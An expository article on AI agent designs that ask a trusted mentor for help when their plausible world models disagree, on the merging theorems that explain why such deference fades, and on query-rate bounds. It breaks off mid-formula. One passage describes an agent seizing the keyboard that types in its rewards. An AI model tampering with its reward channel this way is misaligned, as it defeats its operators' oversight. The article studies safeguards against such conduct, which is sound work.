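# How an agent's deference fades as its plausible world models come to agree

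## What is an agent that defers when its world models disagree?

Some proposed AI agents keep several hypotheses about the world and defer to a trusted human when those hypotheses imply different actions. These designs belong to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from causing harm. They use the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions from the numerical rewards that follow them. Cohen and Hutter (2020) argue in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that designers who could define every bad outcome could program an agent to avoid them all, but that nobody can write such a definition for a complicated environment. An agent that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree can do at least partly without that definition.

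But the agent asks less and less as evidence accumulates, because hypotheses that predict badly lose weight and the rest come to predict alike (this is called merging). Whether the agent stays safe once it has nearly stopped asking depends a good deal on exactly what made it ask.

### Three models of a boiler

Suppose an agent runs the boiler in an apartment building. At each step it can hold the pressure where it is or raise it, and it then receives an observation, such as a gauge reading, and a reward between 0 and 1. The record of actions, observations and rewards so far is the history. A world model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. This agent has three of them, with invented numbers:

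| World model | Weight | Value of holding | Value of raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the boiler is sound | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B: the boiler leaks a little | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C: a seam is cracked and will burst | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent starts with a prior weight for each model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability the model assigned to what happened next, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The updated weights form the posterior. A policy is a rule that picks an action after any history, and its value is the expected future reward from following it, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we consider only two policies here, always hold and always raise.

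Disagreement is the difference between the models' predictions, or between the values they give an action. The models all give holding the same value, but A and C differ by 0.9 on raising. An agent that averaged over its posterior would raise the pressure, since the average value of raising is 0.78 against 0.5 for holding, and it would accept a one-in-ten chance of a burst boiler.

The designs discussed here replace that average with a plausible set, which contains the models that the agent still takes seriously, chosen from the posterior by a stated cut-off. They also add a mentor, a trusted human or policy that can choose an action for the agent. Here the mentor is the building's engineer. The agent defers by handing her the current choice, and the query probability is the chance that it does so at a given step.

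### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks its world models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fixed share β. It then looks for the policy whose worst case over that set is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy π in world model ν and $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ is the plausible set at time t. With β at 0.95, models A and B together weigh only 0.9, so C comes in as well. The worst case of raising is then 0, the worst case of holding is 0.5, and the agent's own choice is to hold. With β at 0.8, A and B suffice, C drops out, and the agent raises with a worst-case value of 0.8. So this one parameter decides whether a one-in-ten suspicion can veto an action.

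Deferral needs a further ingredient. The agent keeps a second posterior, over mentor models, each of which is a policy that the mentor might be following, and it updates this posterior only on steps where the mentor acted. To decide whether to ask, it does the following:

1. It draws one mentor model and one world model at random, each with a chance equal to its weight, and computes X, the value of following that mentor model in that world model.
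2. It computes Y, the best worst-case value from the formula above.
3. It draws a positive random number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2.
4. It defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two mentor models, one in which the engineer always holds and one in which she always raises, and β stays at 0.95, so that Y is 0.5. If the agent draws "always holds", X is also 0.5 and can never exceed Y + Z. The agent draws "always raises" and A with probability 0.3. X is then 0.9, which is 0.4 more than Y, and Z is below 0.4 with probability 0.2. It draws "always raises" and B with probability 0.15. X is then 0.3 more than Y, and Z is below 0.3 with probability 0.15. If it draws "always raises" and C, X is 0. The query probability is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 8 percent.

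Because the noise Z can be arbitrarily small, the agent always has some chance of asking the mentor, however slight the mentor's possible advantage, and it asks more often when that advantage is larger. The clause Y = 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition, covers the case where every policy earns nothing under some plausible model. If model B had predicted ruin from holding, both policies would have had a worst case of 0 and the agent would certainly have deferred. Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some fixed positive amount, which ensures that the zero condition arises only finitely often.

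The agent asks the mentor only if some plausible reading of the mentor's habits would earn more than its own cautious plan. Disagreement among the world models lowers the worst case, which makes room for X to exceed it, but disagreement alone isn't enough to make the agent ask. The rule also doesn't check what the mentor then does. If the engineer raises the pressure and the seam really is cracked, the boiler bursts, so trust in the mentor has to be justified outside the mathematics.

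### The imitator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops the reward. Its agent tries to act as the demonstrator would, "demonstrator" being the imitation learning term for the mentor. Each of the agent's hypotheses is about the demonstrator instead of the environment, and gives the probability that the demonstrator takes each action after a given history. As with the pessimistic agent, only the steps where the demonstrator acted count as evidence about the demonstrator.

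The cut-off differs too. Rank the models by posterior weight, $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$ The n-th model belongs to the plausible set if

$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n),$$

that is, if its weight is at least α times the summed weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α lets in more models. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. Where the models differ, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the probability left over.

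Here is one step, with three models of the engineer:

| Demonstrator model | Weight | Holds | Raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Lowest of the three | | 0.7 | 0 |

If α is 0.05, D3 is included because its weight of 0.1 is above the required 0.05 × 1.0, and the two heavier models are included too. The imitator holds with probability 0.7, never raises the pressure on its own, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. If α is 0.2, D3 is excluded because it would need a weight of at least 0.2. The minimum probabilities become 0.7 for holding and 0.1 for raising, so the imitator sometimes raises the pressure on its own, and the probability of asking drops to 0.2 although the agent has learned nothing new.

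The leftover probability measures only disagreement between the models, so randomness they agree on doesn't add to it. If all three models predicted that the engineer would toss a fair coin, the minimums would be 0.5 and 0.5, leaving nothing over, and the imitator would toss its own coin and never ask.

Cohen and colleagues tested the rule on a toy problem in which a travel agent picks restaurant features for three demanding clients, with about half a million candidate models of how she picks and α set to $10^{-14}$. After 1,000 steps, the model that held nearly all the weight gave one particular choice a probability of 0.222. Another model, roughly four million times less probable, gave it 0.111 and still cleared the cut-off, so the imitator used 0.111. Despite deferring to such unlikely models, the imitator needed only about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client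 left. Choosing α is difficult in general because it should lie a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true demonstrator model, which the designers do not know and have to estimate. Both designs also assume that the class contains a true model, an assumption called realizability.

Many other rules for when an agent should ask a mentor don't involve comparing models. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts for itself if the current state is close to relevant states it has asked about before, and asks otherwise. The imitator, by contrast, asks about a familiar situation if its plausible models still disagree, and doesn't ask about an unfamiliar one if they all agree.

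### Deference and caution

Caution, unlike deference, means avoiding an action because some plausible model rates it badly, whether or not the agent asks anyone. The boiler example shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose the pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 asks once and the engineer holds. That refutes the mentor model on which she always raises, so X equals 0.5 on every later draw and the query probability falls to zero. But holding doesn't test model C. All three world models predicted the same result from it, so their weights stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and raising still has a worst case of 0. The agent will therefore hold the pressure permanently and never ask about it again. It has stopped deferring even though the disagreement that makes it cautious is as large as it was at the start.

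Suppose instead that the engineer raises the pressure and nothing bursts. Model C had made a burst almost certain, so its weight falls to nearly zero. If A and B gave equal probability to what happened, their weights are now two thirds and one third. The worst case for raising the pressure is 0.8, and the agent raises it on its own. It still asks occasionally. When it draws model A, X is 0.9, which is 0.1 more than Y. Z falls below 0.1 one time in twenty, so the overall probability of a query is about 3 percent. No plausible model contains a danger any longer, and the agent still asks only because the mentor's way might earn slightly more than the agent's worst case.

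In this small case the query probability drops to zero at once, but with more varied mentor models it would fall gradually. Cohen and Hutter prove general versions of both parts of the first example. The query probability tends to zero, yet a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event, within a stated class, that has not happened before.

Deference and caution are much more closely linked in the imitator, because any probability it withholds from an action becomes a chance of asking. If its query probability at some step is zero, the minimums sum to one, which can happen only if all the plausible models give identical probabilities at that step. The imitator may still avoid raising the pressure, but only because every plausible model has the engineer avoiding it too. An observer who sees that the imitator doesn't ask can therefore infer that its plausible models agree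 about the present choice, but can infer much less when a pessimistic agent doesn't ask.

### Doubt about the world and doubt about what to value

In Cohen and Hutter's design, each world model predicts rewards as well as observations, so a single posterior over world models represents two kinds of uncertainty. The agent may be unsure how the world works, for instance whether the seam is cracked. It may also be unsure what the reward tracks, since models that predict the same gauge readings can differ on what is rewarded.

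Cohen and Hutter give the example of an agent in Oxford whose operators type in its rewards at a keyboard. In one world model, the reward reflects how satisfied the operators are with the agent's behaviour. In another, it is whatever number is entered at the keyboard. As long as the operators enter their honest opinion, both models predict the same rewards, so the agent cannot tell from ordinary experience which is right. The models disagree about a plan to seize the keyboard, which is worth a great deal in the second model and presumably very little in the first. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from trying the plan to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its plausible set cannot value the plan more highly than the satisfaction model does, so it has a reason to leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter offer this as an informal argument and do not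 claim to have settled the matter.

The deferral rule compares only values, so it treats doubt about whether the boiler is sound the same as doubt about what the reward tracks. Watching the gauges for long enough may settle the first doubt, but it will not settle the second. Even if all the plausible models come to predict the reward correctly, the reward may leave out something the operators care about, and the agent would then have no disagreement left to prompt a question. The imitator has no reward to misread. It is uncertain only about what the demonstrator would do next, and her beliefs and values affect its predictions only through her choices.

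### How far these designs are from working systems

Both agents are idealisations. Cohen and Hutter let the agent consider an infinite class of world models, so computing the exact posterior involves an infinite sum that a machine can only approximate. Planning is even less practical, because the algorithm in their appendix evaluates every possible history up to a horizon. With two actions, ten observations, two reward levels, a discount factor of 0.9 and a precision of 0.01, that horizon is 44 steps and there are more than $10^{70}$ histories. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable" and warns that heuristic approximations might ruin the safety results.

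The imitator needs less computation because it doesn't plan, but it still has to weigh every model in its class. This was manageable for the travel agency because its posterior splits into twelve independent features, which a realistic model of a person would not do. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) took up the imitator's rule as a safeguard for language models. They wrote that finding a tractable approximation was an open question and that no state-of-the-art language model had been trained in a way that reflected the idea.

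An obvious substitute is to train several networks and ask for help when they differ. Menda and co-workers tried something close to this in 2019, with a learner that defers when an ensemble of imitators disagrees enough. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda report that this made the learner more robust, though in environments that restart after a failure. The 2024 paper on language models cautions against relying on ensembles where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities in the posterior. That caution seems right, because networks that all miss the same possibility will agree with each other, and the agent won't ask for help.

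The computation needed to consider several world models is a further obstacle. Under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post announcing the imitation paper, one commenter compared training a neural network to searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and expected efficient algorithms in general to run one hypothesis most of the time. Another replied that efficient algorithms could probably consider several plausible hypotheses, but conceded that anything about neural networks was speculation for now.

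Later proposals try to approach the Bayesian ideal. The "Scientist AI" design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would maintain a posterior over theories, favoring simple ones that fit the data, so that it keeps considering competing explanations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) states that exact Bayesian inference is typically intractable, offers accuracy guarantees that hold only with enough data and computation, and recommends abstaining when uncertainty is large and safety is at stake. Deployed AI systems keep no explicit posterior over rival world models, so they have no plausible set in the sense these definitions require.

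## Why do the models that survive the evidence come to agree?

A world model keeps its weight only if it predicts what happens about as well as its competitors. If one of those competitors is the true model, any surviving model must predict about as well as the true one, which in the long run requires giving nearly the same probabilities. Several theorems make this precise, and they differ in how much agreement they guarantee.

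### Two coins

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds. The posterior odds between two models P and Q are their prior odds multiplied by one factor for each observation:

$$\frac{w(P\mid x)}{w(Q\mid x)} = \frac{w(P)}{w(Q)}\cdot\frac{P(x_1)}{Q(x_1)}\cdot\frac{P(x_2\mid x_1)}{Q(x_2\mid x_1)}\cdots$$

Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability that P gave to the observation divided by the probability that Q gave to it.

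Suppose a coin is fair, and an agent starts with equal weights on two models, one in which the probability of heads is 0.5 and one in which it is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds on the true model by 0.5/0.6, or 5/6, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.4, or 5/4. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 25/24, an increase of about 4 percent.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit of evidence is the nat. A head counts 0.182 nats against the fair coin and a tail counts 0.223 nats for it. The average per flip is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the formula for two outcomes, which here comes to

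$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.0204 .$$

Odds of 1,000 to 1 amount to ln 1000, or about 6.91 nats, so the agent needs about 340 flips on average to reach them. The odds after 340 flips vary widely by chance. They are only 27 to 1 if 179 flips come up heads and about 40,000 to 1 if 161 do, though both counts are within one standard deviation of the expected 170. The wrong model is still ahead in roughly 3 runs out of 100.

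A rival at 0.51 would take about 34,500 flips to reach the same odds, because each flip gives only 0.0002 nats of evidence against it. It lasts about a hundred times as long as the rival at 0.6, but its prediction for the next flip is also ten times closer to the true probability. Models that are hard to rule out tend to predict almost correctly.

The coin argument depends on repetition, since every flip supplies the same amount of evidence on average. In *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, Hutter (2009) explains that the reasoning extends essentially only to processes whose statistics stay the same over time and can be learned from any long enough run. Much of what an agent might face isn't like that. Hutter's examples include a volcanic eruption that changes the climate irreversibly and a single inattentive second at the wheel of a car. A burst boiler doesn't return to its earlier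 state for another trial either.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The idea that two forecasters come to agree as their information grows goes back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937, according to Vovk's *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2018). David Blackwell and Lester Dubins appear to have published the first general theorem in 1962, and it does not require repetition.

The theorem measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any one event. After a history x, this is

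$$d(P,Q\mid x) = \sup_{A}\,\bigl|P(A\mid x) - Q(A\mid x)\bigr|,$$

where A ranges over every event in the infinite future, including events such as "the boiler never bursts". This is a demanding measure. The coins at 0.5 and 0.6 differ by only 0.1 about the next flip, but their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The event "in the long run half the flips are heads" has probability 1 under the first model and 0 under the second.

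Let P be the true process and Q a forecaster's probabilities. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if Q gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P. Blackwell and Dubins proved that under this condition, d(P, Q | x) tends to zero with P-probability 1 as the history grows, so the forecaster's probabilities merge with the true ones.

*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that absolute continuity is also close to necessary for merging. If a forecaster gives every finite history a positive probability and her forecast merges with the truth, the truth must be absolutely continuous with respect to her forecast.

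The condition requires more than giving some chance to every finite sequence of flips. A forecaster who is convinced that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 does that, but she gives no chance to a long-run share of heads of one half, which is certain to occur if the coin is fair. If it is fair, the condition fails, and her forecast for the next flip stays wrong by 0.1 forever.

A Bayesian agent avoids this trap if its prior gives the true model any positive weight. The agent predicts with a mixture ξ, the average of its models' probabilities weighted by the prior, and for any event A

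$$\xi(A) = \sum_{Q} w(Q)\,Q(A) \;\ge\; w(P)\,P(A).$$

If the mixture gives an event A probability zero, P must too, so P is absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture. This holds even if P's weight in the mixture is only one in a trillion. Hutter points out that the result requires only a countable class of models that contains the true one, not independence or stationarity. The argument does not apply if the class lacks the true model. For an agent with a set of priors, agreement across the set requires further conditions.

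The easiest way to see why the theorem holds is to follow the weight of the true model. In the coin example, the fair model starts with weight 0.5, whose inverse is 2. A head changes the weight to 0.5/1.1 and the inverse to 2.2, while a tail changes them to 0.5/0.9 and 1.8. If the coin is fair, the inverse still averages 2 after the toss.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this holds in general. Under the true process, the inverse of the true model's posterior weight stays the same on average (it is a martingale). A positive martingale settles at some finite value with probability 1, so the true model's weight settles above zero. Once it has settled, no likely observation can change it much. An observation changes the weight whenever the mixture and the true model give that observation different probabilities, so the two must give nearly the same probabilities to nearly everything that is likely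 to come.

The same fact limits the chance that an unlucky run of evidence greatly lowers the true model's weight. The chance that the weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If it starts at 0.3, the chance that it ever drops to 0.003 or below is at most 1 percent.

Agreement can fail in one technical case, when probabilities add up over finitely many separate events but not over infinitely many. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational belief allow such probabilities, and Pomatto and colleagues show that agents who use them can start with compatible opinions and still disagree forever. Two such opinions can give every finite record the same probability and differ about the infinite future, so no data could favour one over the other. Cohen and Hutter's agents use ordinary probabilities, which rule this out.

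### Agreement without identification

The agent can end up making the same predictions as the true model without ever finding out which model is true. This merging of predictions requires less than what statisticians call posterior consistency, in which the posterior weight concentrates on the truth. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that posterior consistency holds for almost every truth, as judged by the prior, provided that unlimited data would reveal which model is correct.

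Suppose the rival to the fair coin gives heads probability 0.6 on the first flip, 0.55 on the second, and in general 0.5 + 0.1/t on flip t. The difference shrinks so quickly that even infinitely many flips provide only about 0.033 nats of evidence against the rival, less than two flips provide against a coin that stays at 0.6. If the two models start with equal weights, both will usually keep close to half the weight forever. The agent never learns which model is right, but after a while the choice between them makes almost no difference to any forecast.

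Hutter uses a similar pair of models to argue that an agent may never identify the true model. An agent that always picked the single best-scoring model could switch between the two endlessly. He also considers grouping models that no data could distinguish and asking the agent only to find the right group. That fails too, because whether two models can be distinguished may depend on what happens. For example, two models of a boiler could make identical forecasts forever if the first gauge reading is low, but quite different ones if it is high.

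An agent that defers when its models disagree doesn't have to narrow its plausible set to a single model before it can stop asking. A thousand models can stay in the set permanently, as long as their predictions agree. But the agent will keep asking if even two models still differ about something that matters to the choice.

### The next step and the whole future

Merging in the sense of Blackwell and Dubins covers the entire infinite future. In 1994, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a less demanding version they called weak merging, which requires forecasts to converge only for the next step, or for any fixed number of steps ahead. Hutter notes that convergence in total variation is strictly stronger than one-step convergence.

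A coin example shows the difference between weak and strong merging. Suppose an agent spreads its prior evenly over every possible bias between 0 and 1, then sees h heads in n flips. Its probability for heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin is fair, this tends to one half, so the agent merges weakly. But an even spread puts no weight on any single bias, so however many flips the agent sees, it gives zero probability to a long-run share of heads of exactly one half. A fair coin produces that share with probability 1, so the agent's total variation distance from the truth stays at 1. If the agent also put some prior weight on a bias of exactly one half, it would merge strongly.

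Whether an agent needs weak or strong merging depends on how far ahead it looks. Cohen and Hutter's agent discounts later rewards, so far-off events hardly affect its values. They show that if two models differ by more than some amount in the value they assign to a policy, they must differ by more than half that amount in the probability of some event within a definite number of steps. For a difference in value of 0.1, that number is 29 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 299 with a discount factor of 0.99. Weak merging over a long enough fixed horizon would therefore bring the models' values for a policy together. Strong merging also covers events with no deadline, such as whether a seam ever cracks.

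### Agreement inside the plausible set

When applied to a Bayesian agent, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem is about the average of the agent's models. But a pessimistic agent uses the worst case over the individual models in its plausible set, and those models can be wrong even when their average is right. For example, if two equally weighted models have heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, their average is 0.5, which is correct for a fair coin.

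Cohen and Hutter therefore needed a result about each model in the set, which they call the Merging of Top Opinions lemma. For any share β strictly between 0 and 1, the plausible set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ satisfies, with P-probability 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} d(P,Q\mid x_{<t}) = 0,$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the history before time t. Even the worst member of the set comes to predict as the truth does. If two models each lie within a distance δ of the truth, they lie within 2δ of each other, so disagreement inside the set disappears as well.

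The proof starts from a result in Hutter's paper that Cohen and Hutter call Merge or Leave. For any model Q, the probability Q gave to the history divided by the probability the truth gave to it converges, with probability 1, to a finite limit. If the limit is zero, Q's posterior weight goes to zero and Q leaves. If the limit is positive, the ratio eventually almost stops changing, so Q and the truth must give nearly the same probabilities to what comes next, and Q merges.

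That would finish the proof if the class were finite. With infinitely many models there is a gap, because the plausible set can change with every observation. One badly wrong model could enter the set today, another could replace it tomorrow, a third could replace that one the day after, and so on. Each would eventually leave, as Merge or Leave requires, but the set would still contain a badly wrong model every day.

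Cohen and Hutter rule out an endless supply of newcomers by showing that, with P-probability 1, each model's weight tends to a limit and these limits add up to one. If newcomers kept arriving, some share of the weight would keep moving from model to model. Each newcomer's own weight would tend to zero, and the limits would add up to less than one.

New models eventually stop becoming plausible because late newcomers must come from the far end of the list, where all the remaining models together have very little prior weight. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.1 and the far end starts with a total of one millionth. For the far end to hold 1 percent of the posterior infinitely often, its combined prediction would have to give the history at least 1,000 times the probability that the true model gives it, infinitely often. The chance of exceeding the true model's probability by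 a factor of c infinitely often is at most 1/c, which here is one in a thousand. Starting the far end further along the list makes this chance as small as we like.

The proof then only has to show that the plausible set eventually draws its members from a fixed finite list. Suppose β is 0.95, the models are ranked by their limiting weights, and the last model needed to pass 95 percent has a limiting weight of 0.02. Some longer but still finite list has limiting weights that add up to more than 0.995. Eventually the models on this list hold more than 99 percent of the posterior, which leaves less than 1 percent for any model outside it. But a model eventually needs a weight of nearly 2 percent to get into the plausible set. From then on the set may still change, but only models on the list can enter it. Every model on the list keeps a positive weight in the limit, so every one of them merges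 with the truth. Because the list is finite, they are all close to the truth once the slowest one is.

The lemma depends on β being less than 1. If the plausible set contained the whole class, models that predict very badly would remain in it with tiny weights, and the worst of them would never merge. So part of the agreement comes from the cut-off, which removes the models that still disagree. Setting β closer to 1 to make the agent more cautious keeps more of those models in the set for longer.

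Cohen and Hutter apply the lemma to an agent that acts by combining each world model with the agent's own policy. Each combination forecasts a single long sequence of actions, observations and rewards. The models come to agree about what follows from the agent's actual behaviour, but not necessarily about actions it never takes, which is how the cracked-seam model of the boiler survived.

### Whose probability is it?

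All these results hold "with P-probability 1", and what that guarantees depends on what P represents. Pomatto and colleagues describe two interpretations. If P is the process that generates the data, the theorem is about a learner whose forecasts become accurate. If P is another person's opinion, the theorem is about two people who start with compatible opinions and reach a consensus.

Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, argues for the second interpretation. For a Bayesian, probabilities are somebody's beliefs, so the theorem shows only that the person who holds P believes the two sets of forecasts will converge, not that they will converge if that person is wrong.

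An agent that keeps a posterior is certain, before any data arrive, that its plausible models will come to agree, because every model in its class gives that event probability 1 and so its mixture does too. The agent would be equally certain if the true environment were missing from its class. Its confidence that its doubts will be resolved comes from how its prior was built, so an overseer shouldn't count that confidence as evidence that the doubts will be resolved correctly.

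Vovk also objects to the condition of absolute continuity. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except two rare events, A and B. The first gives A a one-in-a-million chance and B no chance, and the second does the reverse. Neither forecaster's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply to them, however close their forecasts are.

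Vovk's alternative replaces the assumption about truth with a betting game. At each step, two forecasters announce probabilities for the whole future. A third player, Sceptic, starts with one unit of play money against each of them and buys bets at the prices their probabilities imply. He may never go into debt. If his capital against a forecaster grows without limit, he has discredited that forecaster, because fair prices would not let him get so rich without risking debt. Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the two forecasts converge in total variation or he discredits at least one forecaster. This holds for every possible sequence of observations and does not require either forecaster to be right.

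Sceptic bets against both forecasters in favour of a compromise between them. If one forecaster always gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the other always gives it 0.6, he can make the geometric mean of his capital against each grow by about 0.5 percent on every flip, whichever way the coin lands. After 1,000 flips the mean is about 160 times its starting value, so he has multiplied his money at least that much against one of them. If the forecasters keep disagreeing like this, at least one of them will lose their reputation.

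The theorem rules out lasting disagreement only between two forecasters who both pass the test. Sceptic might discredit both, so if none of an agent's models is any good, they can disagree indefinitely while they all fail.

For forecasts one step ahead, Vovk's earlier paper gives an exact formula, valid after any number of steps, relating Sceptic's gains to the accumulated disagreement. For forecasts of the infinite future, he writes that all the results he knows of are asymptotic. They guarantee that forecasters who keep passing the test eventually agree, but don't limit how long that takes.

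## How fast does deference fade?

For some simple learning problems, a little arithmetic shows how often an agent will ask before its plausible models agree.

### A threshold on a line

Suppose the boiler's gauge gives an independent, uniformly random reading between 0 and 1 at every step, and the engineer opens a relief valve whenever the reading is at or above a fixed threshold. The agent doesn't know the threshold, so each possible value is a model of the engineer. The agent asks only when the thresholds that fit the engineer's past choices imply different actions for the current reading.

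If she left the valve shut at 0.42 and opened it at 0.57, the threshold lies between those two readings. For any reading outside that interval, all the thresholds still consistent with her choices imply the same action, so the agent acts without asking. When a reading falls inside the interval, the agent asks her, and her answer moves one end of the interval inwards.

After n readings, the nearest one on each side of the threshold is about 1/n away on average. The disputed interval is therefore about 2/n wide, and its width is the query probability. The questions that the agent skipped make no difference, because those readings lay outside the interval and her answers could not have narrowed it. The expected number of queries up to step T is roughly

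$$\sum_{n=1}^{T}\frac{2}{n} \approx 2\ln T,$$

which is about 9 by step 100, 18 by step 10,000 and 28 by step one million. The agent asks as often in its first 100 steps as in the next 9,900. If it could choose which readings to ask about, it could halve the interval each time, and 13 questions would narrow it at least as far as those 18 do. But an agent running a boiler has to deal with whatever reading comes.

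### Selective sampling and the disagreement coefficient

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, called this method selective sampling. Their "region of uncertainty" contains every input that two hypotheses classify differently although both fit the data. The probability that a new input falls in this region is an upper limit on both the error of any hypothesis that fits and the chance that one more random example will reduce that error. The learner asks fewer questions over time because informative inputs become rare. If the answers contain no noise and the hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis, a low query rate means a low error rate.

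That holds only if the learner compares all the hypotheses that fit the data. The paper also describes a shortcut in which a single neural network queries inputs where its output is between 0.1 and 0.9. In the example, the target had two separate parts, and the first random sample missed one of them. After ten rounds of querying and retraining, the network still missed that part and queried only near the other. Its uncertainty didn't reflect how much it differed from other networks that fit the data equally well. To fix this, Cohn and colleagues proposed tracking the most general and most specific concepts that fit the data, and querying where the two differ.

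How fast the region shrinks depends on the class of hypotheses. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), Steve Hanneke introduced the standard measure, the disagreement coefficient, in 2007. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, defines it for a classifier h as

$$\theta_h = \sup_{r>0}\frac{\mathbb{P}\bigl(\mathrm{DIS}(B(h,r))\bigr)}{r}.$$

B(h, r) is the set of classifiers in the class that disagree with h on at most a fraction r of the inputs, and DIS is the set of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. Thresholds within r of the true one disagree over an interval of width 2r, so the coefficient is 2, which is the factor of 2 in 2 ln T.

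The coefficient can be much larger if the engineer opens the valve only for readings inside a band. Hanneke shows that it is then 4 or the inverse of the band's width, whichever is larger, so a band covering one hundredth of the scale gives a coefficient of 100. Until a reading lands in that band, any new reading might be in it, so the agent asks at every step, for 100 steps on average. After that it only has to locate the band's two edges, which takes about 20 more queries by step 10,000.

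*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) states that when a class contains a perfect classifier and the coefficient is finite, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) adapts arguments of this kind to learners that classify inputs one at a time. But a band can be arbitrarily narrow, so no single limit on the number of queries holds for every band. *Activized Learning* makes a similar point about many other problems: in the worst case, a learner that chooses its questions needs as many answers as one that doesn't.

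The logarithm also requires the class to contain a perfect classifier. If the engineer is inconsistent, or relies on something the agent's models leave out, even the best model will sometimes be wrong. For this case, *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) gives a bound on the number of queries with a term proportional to the number of inputs, and notes that no method can avoid such a term in the worst case. The query rate may then level off above zero.

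### Inputs that do not arrive at random

These rates assume independent inputs from a fixed distribution. A boiler that warms up slowly might instead give readings of 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on, rising towards a threshold of 0.5. Each reading falls in the disputed interval, so the agent asks at every step forever.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a standard that a learner must meet on any sequence of inputs, even one an adversary picks. At each step the learner either answers or says "I don't know", and it observes the output only in the second case. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and failures must be rare. The standard also limits how often the learner can say "I don't know". With a finite class of hypotheses and no noise, a learner can meet the standard by answering only when all the surviving hypotheses agree. Each "I don't know" then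 eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses says it at most N − 1 times.

With 1,000 possible thresholds, the agent can ask at most 999 times, which happens if the true threshold is the highest and the readings rise one step at a time. With random readings and a threshold near the middle, it would ask about 14 times. So two agents with the same models and the same rule for asking can differ about seventyfold in how often they ask, because of the order in which they encounter situations.

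How fast deference fades also depends on the structure of the hypothesis class. In one of the paper's examples, a certain patron starts a fight whenever he is at a bar, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. Twenty patrons can form about a million crowds, but there are only 380 ways to assign the two roles. A learner that compares these 380 hypotheses says "I don't know" at most 379 times.

A learner that refuses to guess can need many more questions. For example, suppose a rule holds only if every condition on some unknown list is met. With n candidate conditions, a learner that may guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ questions. For 40 candidate conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions. Noise also increases the number of observations needed. By Li and colleagues' bound, 185 flips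 are enough to learn a coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, but getting within 0.01 takes about 18,400.

The definition limits how often the learner can say "I don't know", even when none of its hypotheses is true, although its answers may then be wrong. So an observer can't infer that one of the hypotheses was right just because the learner has stopped saying "I don't know".

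### The imitator's bound

The imitator has to cope with noise and with inputs that depend on its own actions, since its demonstrator may act at random and whatever it does affects what it sees next. Cohen and colleagues still prove a finite bound. Let $q_t$ be the query probability at step t, |A| the number of available actions, and w the prior weight of the true demonstrator model. Then

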